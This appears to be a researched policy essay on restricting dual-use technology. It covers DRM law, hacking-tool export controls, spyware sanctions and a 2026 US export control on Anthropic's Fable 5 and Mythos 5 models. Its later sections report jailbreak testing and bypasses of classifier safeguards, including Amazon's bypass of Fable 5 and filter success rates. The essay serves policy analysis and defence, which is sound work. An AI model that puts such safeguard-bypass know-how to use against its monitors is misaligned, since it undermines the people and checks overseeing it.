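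The Sony case fits Doctorow's argument almost exactly, but the later history of music fits it less well. Sony recalled the discs, and by 2009 the big record companies had given up copy locks on most of the downloads they sold. In January 2012, a few weeks after Doctorow warned about it in his talk, Congress shelved a bill to block websites accused of piracy. Listeners moved to streaming services, which keep the catalogue on their own servers. So failed restrictions do not always lead to harsher ones, because sometimes customers resist and companies find a way to make money that needs less control over other people's computers.

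### Permission to test

The 1998 law lets the Librarian of Congress grant three-year exemptions. The first for security research came in 2006, after the Sony affair, and covered only CDs whose copy protection created security flaws. The Librarian added computer games in 2010 and consumer devices, cars, voting machines and some medical devices in 2015. The Librarian removed the list of device types in 2018, and since 2021 a researcher who breaks some other law no longer loses the exemption automatically. But the exemptions only let people break a lock themselves, not distribute a tool for breaking it.

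In the 2024 round, described in the Federal Register (2024), nobody opposed renewing the exemption for security research. Researchers also asked for a new exemption to test whether generative AI systems would produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. They feared that bypassing the systems' safeguards, including account checks, might break the 1998 law. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported their request. It thought the law did not apply to most of their work, but that certain prompts might count as breaking a digital lock. It also accepted academics' accounts of a "chilling effect".

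The Librarian refused, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. The Register agreed that the research was important but said the researchers' difficulties came from AI companies' control over their own platforms. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", the relevant section of the law, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

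Some security people welcomed the Copyright Office's reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the Office also said common AI research techniques do not by themselves break the law. That removes some of the legal risk, but it does not help researchers whose accounts the provider has closed, and an exemption would not have helped them either.

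In the next round, now under way, Blaze and Bellovin's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* asked for the security-research exemption to continue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the medical-device repair exemption, which has opponents. The renewed exemptions would run until October 2030.

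### Phones and consoles that people choose

Games consoles have rejected unapproved games since the 1980s, partly for commercial reasons. Microsoft has sold the Xbox at a loss and takes a share of what other companies earn from software for it. When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, outsiders could not write programs for it, and Zittrain's later book treated the phone as a sign of a locked-down future. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm reviewed the book, and Laboratorium's *Dr. Generative* (2010) sums up their reaction as "We're not so sure". Apple had opened its App Store in 2008, and outsiders have since written roughly two million apps for it. Approval evidently leaves room for much invention, though nobody can count the programs never written because Apple would have rejected them.

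The locks do improve security. Google reported that in 2018, Android phones that had installed software from outside its store were about eight times as likely to have harmful apps as phones that had used only the store. Some of that difference must come from who installs such software and where they live, and Google has an interest in the result. Still, few iPhone owners ever have to remove a virus, and most people seem happy to accept the restrictions in exchange for security. Many Android users never install programs from outside the store, though Android has long allowed it.

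The drawbacks of locking down a device fall mostly on other people. If a spy agency breaks into an iPhone, the lock that keeps out ordinary malware also prevents the owner from examining the system properly. Since 2020 Apple has lent more open iPhones to researchers it selects, much as AI companies give selected defenders early access to models. Zittrain's prediction about governments has also come true. In April 2024 the Chinese government ordered Apple to remove the encrypted messaging apps WhatsApp and Signal from its store in China, and Apple did so. iPhone owners there have no easy way to install an app that Apple does not offer.

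The 2024 American rules let owners break the locks on phones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers to install software of their choice, but the rules don't cover games consoles.

In his talk, Doctorow also relayed a fear that new PCs would start only operating systems with an approved signature. PCs did get signature checks, which block some malware that loads before the operating system, but on most PCs the owner can switch them off. Someone who dislikes a locked phone can therefore still buy a computer that runs anything. Zittrain thought locked and open devices could complement each other, with inventors trying out ideas on PCs first. A legal ban on certain programs could not leave open computers available, because anyone who wanted a banned program would use one. The iPhone's popularity is good evidence that people will accept a locked device, but much weaker evidence that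 they would accept a law against owning an unlocked one.

### Is an AI model a general-purpose device?

Howard applies the argument about computers to AI, claiming that no developer can guarantee a model is harmless, just as nobody can make a pen that is unable to write a blackmail note. Howard therefore argues that rules requiring the model itself to be safe would force developers to keep it on their own servers and offer the public only a narrow, filtered service. The few people with full access would gain enormous power over everyone else, and others would try to steal the weights or train their own models.

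AI models are only loosely comparable to general-purpose computers. A computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but a model's skills come from training and vary widely between models. The models of 2023 were far worse at finding and exploiting flaws than those of 2026. A regulator can measure that skill and apply rules only to models above a certain level. But once a model is good at finding flaws, Howard's point holds, because no developer can make it find them only for people who intend to fix them.

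Howard is also right that nobody can guarantee a model's safety, but a safeguard can be useful without a guarantee. In early 2025 Anthropic tested new filters on one of its Claude models with 10,000 computer-written attempts to extract dangerous information, mainly about weapons of mass destruction. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Soon afterwards, four people still got past the filters on all eight levels of a public contest.

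At a success rate of 4.4 percent per attempt, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent tries (1 − 0.956^16 ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that sees a run of suspicious requests can close the account. Hacking is also harder to filter than weapons chemistry because many legitimate requests look like malicious ones, as the repair requests to Fable 5 showed.

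Howard would rather regulate what people do with models, by making users liable for harm and requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Liability works on companies and people the police can find, which leaves out many of the criminals and foreign agencies that break into computers. Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's warning that weights are easy to steal.

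*AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (Togelius, 2023) concludes that effective regulation "would need to regulate personal computing", because the mathematics behind AI runs on any computer and researchers can replace one method with another. Any general-purpose computer can in principle do the mathematics, but it may take too long to be practical. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. A top gaming graphics card of the time could do roughly 10^14 a second, so a single card would have needed more than 6,000 years.

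A hundred thousand such cards working together perfectly would have taken about three weeks, so Howard takes the idea of pooling gamers' computers seriously. But home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, and nobody is known to have trained a leading model that way. Running a finished model takes much less computing than training one. Once the weights are on a private machine, a rule against using them faces the same difficulties as the rule against DeCSS.

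## What happened when hacking tools were put under control?

Programs for breaking into computers are a closer precedent for offensive AI than programs for copying DVDs, because defenders need hacking tools too. Governments have tried several times to restrict these tools, most ambitiously in 2013, when the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but the first version of the controls also restricted defenders. The United States took eight years to adopt a version that its security industry could accept.

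### The same tool for testing and attacking

Many organisations pay "penetration testers" to break into their networks and report how they did it. A tester scans the network to see which machines respond and what software they run, looks for flaws in that software, and uses an exploit to show that a flaw is real. A criminal takes the same steps without the owner's permission, and the same programs work for both.

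This caused a public row in 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Newspapers compared it to handing out weapons, and Farmer lost a job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over it. The predicted wave of break-ins did not follow. In late 1996 Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and judged that roughly two-thirds had serious weaknesses. He had not asked permission, and almost none of the sites contacted him about the scan.

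SATAN only reported flaws, but Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, also exploits them. The user picks an exploit, which breaks into the target, and a "payload", the code that then runs there. The payload can be harmless, such as opening the calculator to show that the exploit worked, or harmful, such as giving the user control of the machine. Critics complained that Moore was letting people with little skill break into computers. Supporters replied that criminals already had exploits, and that companies fixed flaws faster once anyone could demonstrate them. Metasploit is now a standard tool for security testers, and attackers use it too.

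### The 2013 definition

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, reporters found that Western companies had supplied surveillance technology to some of the region's most repressive governments. Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers* (2016) names Italy's Hacking Team and Germany's FinFisher among the suppliers. FinFisher's spyware could copy files and messages from an infected computer and switch on its microphone. Bahrain's authorities allegedly used it on about 77 computers, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*. Britain and France proposed export controls, and the Wassenaar countries agreed to them in December 2013.

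Under the definition, intrusion software had to be specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program" to run instructions from outside. Many exploits work the second way. For example, an attacker might send a program more text than it has reserved space for, so that the excess overwrites the address of the program's next instruction and the program runs the attacker's code.

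The drafters saw the danger to researchers and left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. Instead, they controlled the systems that create it, deliver it or communicate with it, such as the console police use to operate spyware on a suspect's phone. They also controlled the "technology", meaning the know-how, for developing it. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they meant to curb the trade in surveillance systems, not researchers' exploits.

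Researchers thought the drafters had failed. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) pointed out that antivirus programs and security patches also change how other software runs. Microsoft's Detours, a library that programmers use to monitor and repair software, fitted both the new definition and the list of controlled tools. The exemption for exploits themselves did not help much, because the rules still controlled the tools that researchers increasingly exchanged. These tools found flaws and generated exploits automatically, as the AI models of 2026 do.

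In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, identified a deeper problem. The definition depended on the intent of the people who wrote the vulnerable program, although export officials like technical definitions because these avoid arguments about intent. A program has no "standard" path apart from what its programmers meant it to do, and nobody can reliably work that out from the code. If anyone could, finding vulnerabilities would be easy. Knowing what the programmers meant also doesn't show whether the person breaking into the program is a criminal or a tester.

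In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson defended the text as narrowly tailored. Bratus and colleagues did not oppose controlling spyware, and proposed defining it by whether it secretly sends a user's data elsewhere, since spying is impossible without that.

### The 2015 draft and the reaction to it

Wassenaar decisions take effect in a country only when it writes them into its own rules. The American draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), was stricter than the security industry had feared. It required a licence to export anywhere except Canada, and it explicitly covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally refuse a licence for any product that had or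 supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Testers can add new exploits to most penetration-testing products, so "supported" could have covered many of them. The bureau admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked the public.

The proposed rule received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters mainly objected that the definitions were too broad and technically inaccurate, that legitimate security work would need too many licences, and that the control on know-how could cripple research. Martin and Willis (2015), from Google's legal and security teams, expected the company to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers discussed flaws across borders by e-mail, in bug trackers and in person. The bureau had estimated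 58 minutes of paperwork per application. At that rate, 10,000 applications would take one employee almost five years, not counting the wait for answers.

Independent researchers worried about lawyers' fees, and some were too young to apply for a licence. Katie Moussouris, who then worked for a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, told The Register (2015) that security research was "increasingly a young person's game". Microsoft warned that licensing would slow the response to attacks. These forecasts came mostly from people who stood to lose from the rule, and nobody could check them because the United States never put the draft into force. It received so many objections that it dropped the draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

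### Effects that people could document

Other countries had already applied the 2013 controls, and some researchers changed their plans. The best-known case is Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers break into phones for prize money and the sponsor passes the flaws to the manufacturers. HP withdrew as sponsor of the November 2015 contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the rules. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, the organiser, Dragos Ruiu (2015), called it the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. HP's Jewel Timpe told Threatpost that the company could not find a quick way to license the exploits, which had to go to HP and then to the manufacturer during the contest. Ruiu put HP's legal costs at a million dollars, a figure Timpe would not confirm.

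The damage was temporary. Childs (2017), in *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, reported from Tokyo in October 2017 on the largest mobile contest yet, with over $500,000 in prizes. The Wassenaar countries had still not softened their wording by then. Ruiu and Timpe had found Canada's version of the same rules much clearer than Japan's, so part of the trouble was how Japan applied them.

In another case, reported by the blog RCE Security, a student left details out of a published dissertation because the definitions were unclear. Few other cases are documented. The European Union adopted the 2013 controls fairly quickly, and *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) describes a debate there about applying them consistently, without the uproar seen in the United States. European security research did not collapse. But researchers who dropped a project or kept a flaw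 to themselves would leave no record, so the controls could have done more harm than the few known cases suggest.

### What changed in 2017 and 2021

In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries changed the text in three ways. They replaced the broad terms "operation" and "communication with" in the equipment and software controls with "command and control", meaning the remote direction of intrusion software, but still controlled tools that generate or deliver it. They excluded products that only deliver ordinary software updates. They also exempted know-how that people exchange to get a vulnerability fixed or to respond to an attack.

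The United States published its own rule in October 2021, postponed its start to March 2022, and made final changes that May. The rule still starts from the technical definition, but a new exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, allows most exports without a licence, depending on who receives the tool and what the exporter knows about its intended use.

| | 2015 draft | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
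| Where exporters need a licence | Everywhere except Canada | Sanctioned countries such as Iran; government buyers in a longer list of countries; many private buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| Reporting flaws and responding to attacks | No specific exemption | Know-how is exempt for any recipient, and tools are exempt for private recipients outside sanctioned countries |
| Expected misuse | Officials judge each application | The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool without the system owner's permission |

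The last row comes close to distinguishing testers from attackers. An American company can sell a penetration-testing product to a French bank without a licence, unless it has reason to think the buyer will attack somebody else's network. The export rules don't cover software that anyone can download from a public website, so the free version of Metasploit needs no licence, and criminals can download it too.

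### Germany's law against hacking tools

From August 2007, Germany made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to prepare a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" was to commit it. The law implemented a Council of Europe treaty that explicitly protects authorised testing, but the German text did not repeat that protection. Parliament's upper house warned that the law might criminalise honest testers, and some researchers took exploits off their websites. A computer magazine reported the government's information-security agency to prosecutors for distributing a password cracker, but the prosecutors declined to act.

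Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court: a manager at a penetration-testing company, a Berlin professor who gave security tools to students, and a Linux user. The professor knew that a few students had misused the tools. One of the tools was nmap, a scanner that both administrators and attackers use to map a network.

The judges rejected all three complaints in May 2009 because the law did not apply to what the complainants were doing. BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) holds that the law does not cover a program merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Its developer must have intended it for crime, and that intention must be outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or in how the developer advertises it. Dual-use tools like nmap therefore fall outside the law. Testers may even obtain real malware from criminal forums if they use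 it with the system owner's permission.

Germany's Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, had told the court that a program's purpose depends on how somebody uses it. The judges partly avoided the problem by looking at the developer's conduct as well as the code. Their ruling gave testers most of what they wanted, after almost two years of uncertainty. It did not protect researchers from the separate offence of unauthorised access. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer who had used a password found in a company's software to look into its database and had reported that customer data was exposed.

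### Attackers do use the published tools

There is fairly good evidence that researchers who publish offensive tools also help attackers. In 2020 Paul Litvak, of the security company Intezer, searched malware samples and incident reports for traces of 129 open-source offensive tools. He found that attackers of all kinds used them, from petty criminals to government hacking groups. Attackers rarely used the tools that took expertise to operate, and Litvak suggested that researchers make their tools harder to use. A capable AI model could supply the missing expertise. The security company Recorded Future found that two penetration-testing products, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, accounted for about a quarter of the servers it identified in 2020 as controlling malware.

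Counts like these probably exaggerate how much attackers rely on public tools, since investigators recognise a well-known tool more easily than a private one, and some of the servers may have belonged to testers. They also don't measure how many attacks would have failed without the tools, since a skilled group would often have written its own. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which caused billions of dollars of damage, used a technique from Mimikatz, a public program for extracting passwords from Windows, but it also used an exploit stolen from the NSA.

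The hacking tool Cobalt Strike gives a rough idea of what control over distribution can do. Its maker, Fortra, screens buyers, but criminals used pirated copies. In 2023 Fortra and Microsoft obtained an American court order against servers running those copies, and police in several countries later took down hundreds more. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. The company has an interest in reporting a large drop, and some attackers had moved to other tools. Paying customers kept access to the product throughout.

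### Controls on the companies that sell spyware

Governments have had clearer successes against particular spyware companies. In November 2021 the United States barred American companies from supplying technology without a licence to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware. An American defence contractor considered buying NSO the next year but gave up after the White House objected. Israel reportedly reduced the number of countries where its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022 during a criminal investigation, and German prosecutors later charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence.

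*Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, concludes that export controls and sanctions "have yielded significant results". Licence applications give governments a record of who sells what to whom, and governments can sanction a company soon after a scandal. But the study also found 188 companies in 31 countries making spyware and other surveillance tools. Korzak points out that companies can move to countries with weaker rules and that Israel, home to several of the best-known companies, is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Several EU governments were Pegasus customers themselves.

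The effects of sanctions can also fade. The United States sanctioned Intellexa, the group behind Predator spyware, in March 2024. Much of Predator's known network became inactive, but researchers saw it active again within months, and in December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to the group. Nobody has reliable figures for the whole trade, so it is possible to show that controls hurt particular companies but not that they reduced spying. Bromley and Maletta also want the EU to find out how export rules treat spyware that customers use as an online service, a question that also applies to hosted AI models.

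### Does it help to write rules about purpose?

The Wassenaar definition described what code could do, which alarmed American defenders. Germany's law referred to a program's purpose from the start, but defenders there feared that courts would apply it to any tool suitable for crime. Most of the complaints stopped once American officials considered the recipient and the expected use, and German judges ruled that being suitable for crime was not enough. Sanctions on named spyware companies never caused defenders much trouble. Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text, told Axios (*When governments turn spyware on citizens*, 2018) that export controls on software are "hard to do with surgical precision", and suggested sanctioning misbehaving countries instead.

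This is good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence of how much harm the broad wording did. Much of the case against it rests on predictions about an American draft that never took effect, and the documented harm amounts to one contest, one dissertation and a few similar episodes. The 2021 rule also still starts from the technical definition, so it is not a clean test of a rule based on purpose alone. A rule that spares defenders may spare attackers too, because intent is hard to prove. Rules about buyers work only when someone knows who the buyer is. Fortra can check its customers, but the developers of a freely downloadable tool usually don't know who is using it.

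## What happened when the United States put two AI models under export control in 2026?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic could see which accounts were using Fable 5 but did not know its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes it as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train one.

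### From the release to the shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In April, it gave Mythos Preview to twelve American companies, and later to about forty more, under its Project Glasswing programme. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a list of 111 other organisations, many of them abroad, and later heard that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it cut off the company's access soon after the government asked. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials first threatened export controls over that case.

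On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, while Fable 5, with much stricter safeguards, went to the public. Sources close to Anthropic say that the company had told the government about the launch and that officials did not object, or even approved it.

Two days later Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but stressed that other companies' leading models were also a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

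Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. Officials say they had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*.

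The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before the company sent either model abroad or gave access to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the text. Under the rule on deemed exports, the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they conclude that such a ban locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models. They point out that up to 70 percent of technical staff there are foreign-born, but the legal term "foreign person" excludes citizens and permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other.

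By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model. Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, suspects that officials wanted this result. "Their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included," he says in Stokel-Walker's *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (2026). This is a guess about motives, but it fits the officials' request earlier that day that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the models.

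### The government's case and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no evidence for this risk. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick relied on deals with military intelligence users from a short list of countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. Lawyers also doubt that using a hosted model counts as an export.

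Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the fuller explanation that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the next day. According to Sacks, only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos, and a trusted partner had got past them. He said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because none had reached Mythos's level.

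Anthropic denies refusing to resolve the issue. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that probably no company can achieve perfect resistance to bypasses, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop almost all new releases.

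Fable 5's safeguards rely partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many probably harmless requests too, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor bypass gets the model to answer some of these probably harmless requests. A serious bypass gives users access to a dangerous ability, and a "universal" one gives them access to a range of dangerous abilities.

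Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got only into the margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The researchers had also obtained one working demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic tried at least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce it. These are the company's own tests, but officials have published no findings that contradict them. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's paper, agreed that the government's response was out of proportion to the paper's contents.

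The government had a better argument than the one about Amazon's bypass. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass. If both statements are true, there is reason to worry about releasing the same underlying model to the public, however minor the first bypass was. But that reason applied equally on 9 June, when officials let the launch go ahead, and on 1 July, when Fable 5 came back.

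### How the models came back

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

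Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release;
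- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The 99 percent figure counts against Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's paper, at least for that one technique. The warning that a fix would hurt defenders is better supported. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Within days, users were complaining about tighter coding restrictions and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

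Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a bypass adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first point, so Anthropic is helping to write a scale on which its own incident looks minor. The criteria are still sensible, and neither the industry nor the government had an agreed set on 12 June.

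### The open letter, claim by claim

Alex Stamos and other security leaders published their letter to Lutnick on Sunday 14 June. It had over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios, and 126 when SC Media reported on it later that week. The 126 included at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. The signers knew security work well, but Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signers had not yet read Amazon's paper. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of what practitioners think about restricting such tools than of how serious the bypass was.

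The signers claimed that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's tests support this for what Amazon got out of Fable 5, but not for Mythos 5. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and Anthropic says that no other model hacks as well. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which model is better, and Mythos Preview was the predecessor of the model under control.

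The order did take the best models away from defenders, as the letter claimed, but some lost more than others. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, and its safeguards blocked so much security work that they became a joke among practitioners on launch day. Glasswing members lost more. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had used a Mythos model to combine minor bugs in its own code and test whether an attacker could exploit them. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, criticised the letter and pointed out that most defenders never had such a model. He also said that the letter's statements contradict each other. They are in some tension, because if GPT-5.5 does the same job, defenders who lose Fable 5 can switch to it. The signers could answer that even a slightly better model matters when attackers and defenders are racing to find the same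 bugs.

The effect on defenders also depends on whether finding bugs is what holds them back. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, about 6 percent. Krikorian concludes that the people who assess and repair flaws are in short supply. That backlog could have kept maintainers busy through an 18-day pause in bug-finding, although they may have wanted the models' help with repairs.

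The letter's call for rules based on scientific evidence, made democratically and enforced openly, has the strongest support. Lutnick's letter was private and gave no technical explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's assessment of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, which the law did not require them to do. Officials may have had good reason to keep the details of an unrepaired bypass secret, but that doesn't explain why they published no standard for deciding when a bypass justifies a recall.

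Many critics of the order would accept a government power to stop a model's release. AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the letter, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that governments have a right to regulate companies and technologies. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear procedures. Krikorian is inclined to believe the officials who saw the security briefings, and thinks an export control can provide "friction and time". However, Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, while Anthropic said it had seen no serious one. Krikorian complains that the public record gives outsiders no way to decide between the two accounts.

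EFF raised the possibility that the order was a punishment. It objects that rival models were catching up, yet their makers faced only a voluntary testing scheme. Sacks and the White House deny any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The record fits more than one motive. Officials complained to Axios about Anthropic's attitude and the politics of an expert it had enlisted, which have little to do with national security. But the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and the government soon reviewed an OpenAI model too.

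### Reactions abroad

European politicians responded within a day, and Euronews (2026) collected many calls for investment in home-grown AI. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown the start of "the AI war", according to The Verge's *Trump's Anthropic shutdown just made the case for non-American AI* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the episode to argue that Britain needed its own AI, though he did not name the United States. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026), in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, found the same argument in India.

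The order clearly caused these statements, but a European alternative would be hard to build. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* notes that European AI companies have fallen behind and that the continent lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them. Some European researchers want huge joint investments. Others think Europe cannot catch up and should secure access to American models through contracts and trade policy.

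The most cited reaction, and the easiest to misread, is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used a month later to analyse its break-in. The Chinese company opened the model to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order. GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026) gives the time as 17:21, which matches the 5:21 p.m. at which Anthropic received Lutnick's letter. Z.ai's announcement mentioned leading models that "suddenly become unavailable". Z.ai released the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

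GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. A model that large takes a long time to train, so the order did not cause Z.ai to build it. The order did shape how Z.ai advertised the model, and it may have led Z.ai to announce it earlier, since The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Z.ai had published neither weights nor test results at that point. Within a week GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, but those rankings exclude Fable 5 because its weights are not public. The same article says that Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If so, America's earlier controls on chips probably influenced the model far more than the June order did.

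Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day after Z.ai's announcement, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. They are probably right about Sakana's sales pitch, but Rio's model must have been almost finished before the order became known. They also argue that the United States lost trust that it will struggle to regain. This is plausible, since a foreign bank that saw a model become unavailable in one evening has a reason to keep a second supplier. But the growth in Chinese models' market share that they cite began long before June, so it can't be used to measure the order's effect.

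### GPT-5.6 and the rules since

Ten days before the export control order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of AI models and disclaimed any licensing of them. Developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

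The government pressured OpenAI before that deadline. Officials reviewed its GPT-5.6 models before their general release in July, and OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the review as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes it as a government-mandated preview. OpenAI was affected less than Anthropic, because a delay before launch does not cut off customers who already depend on a model.

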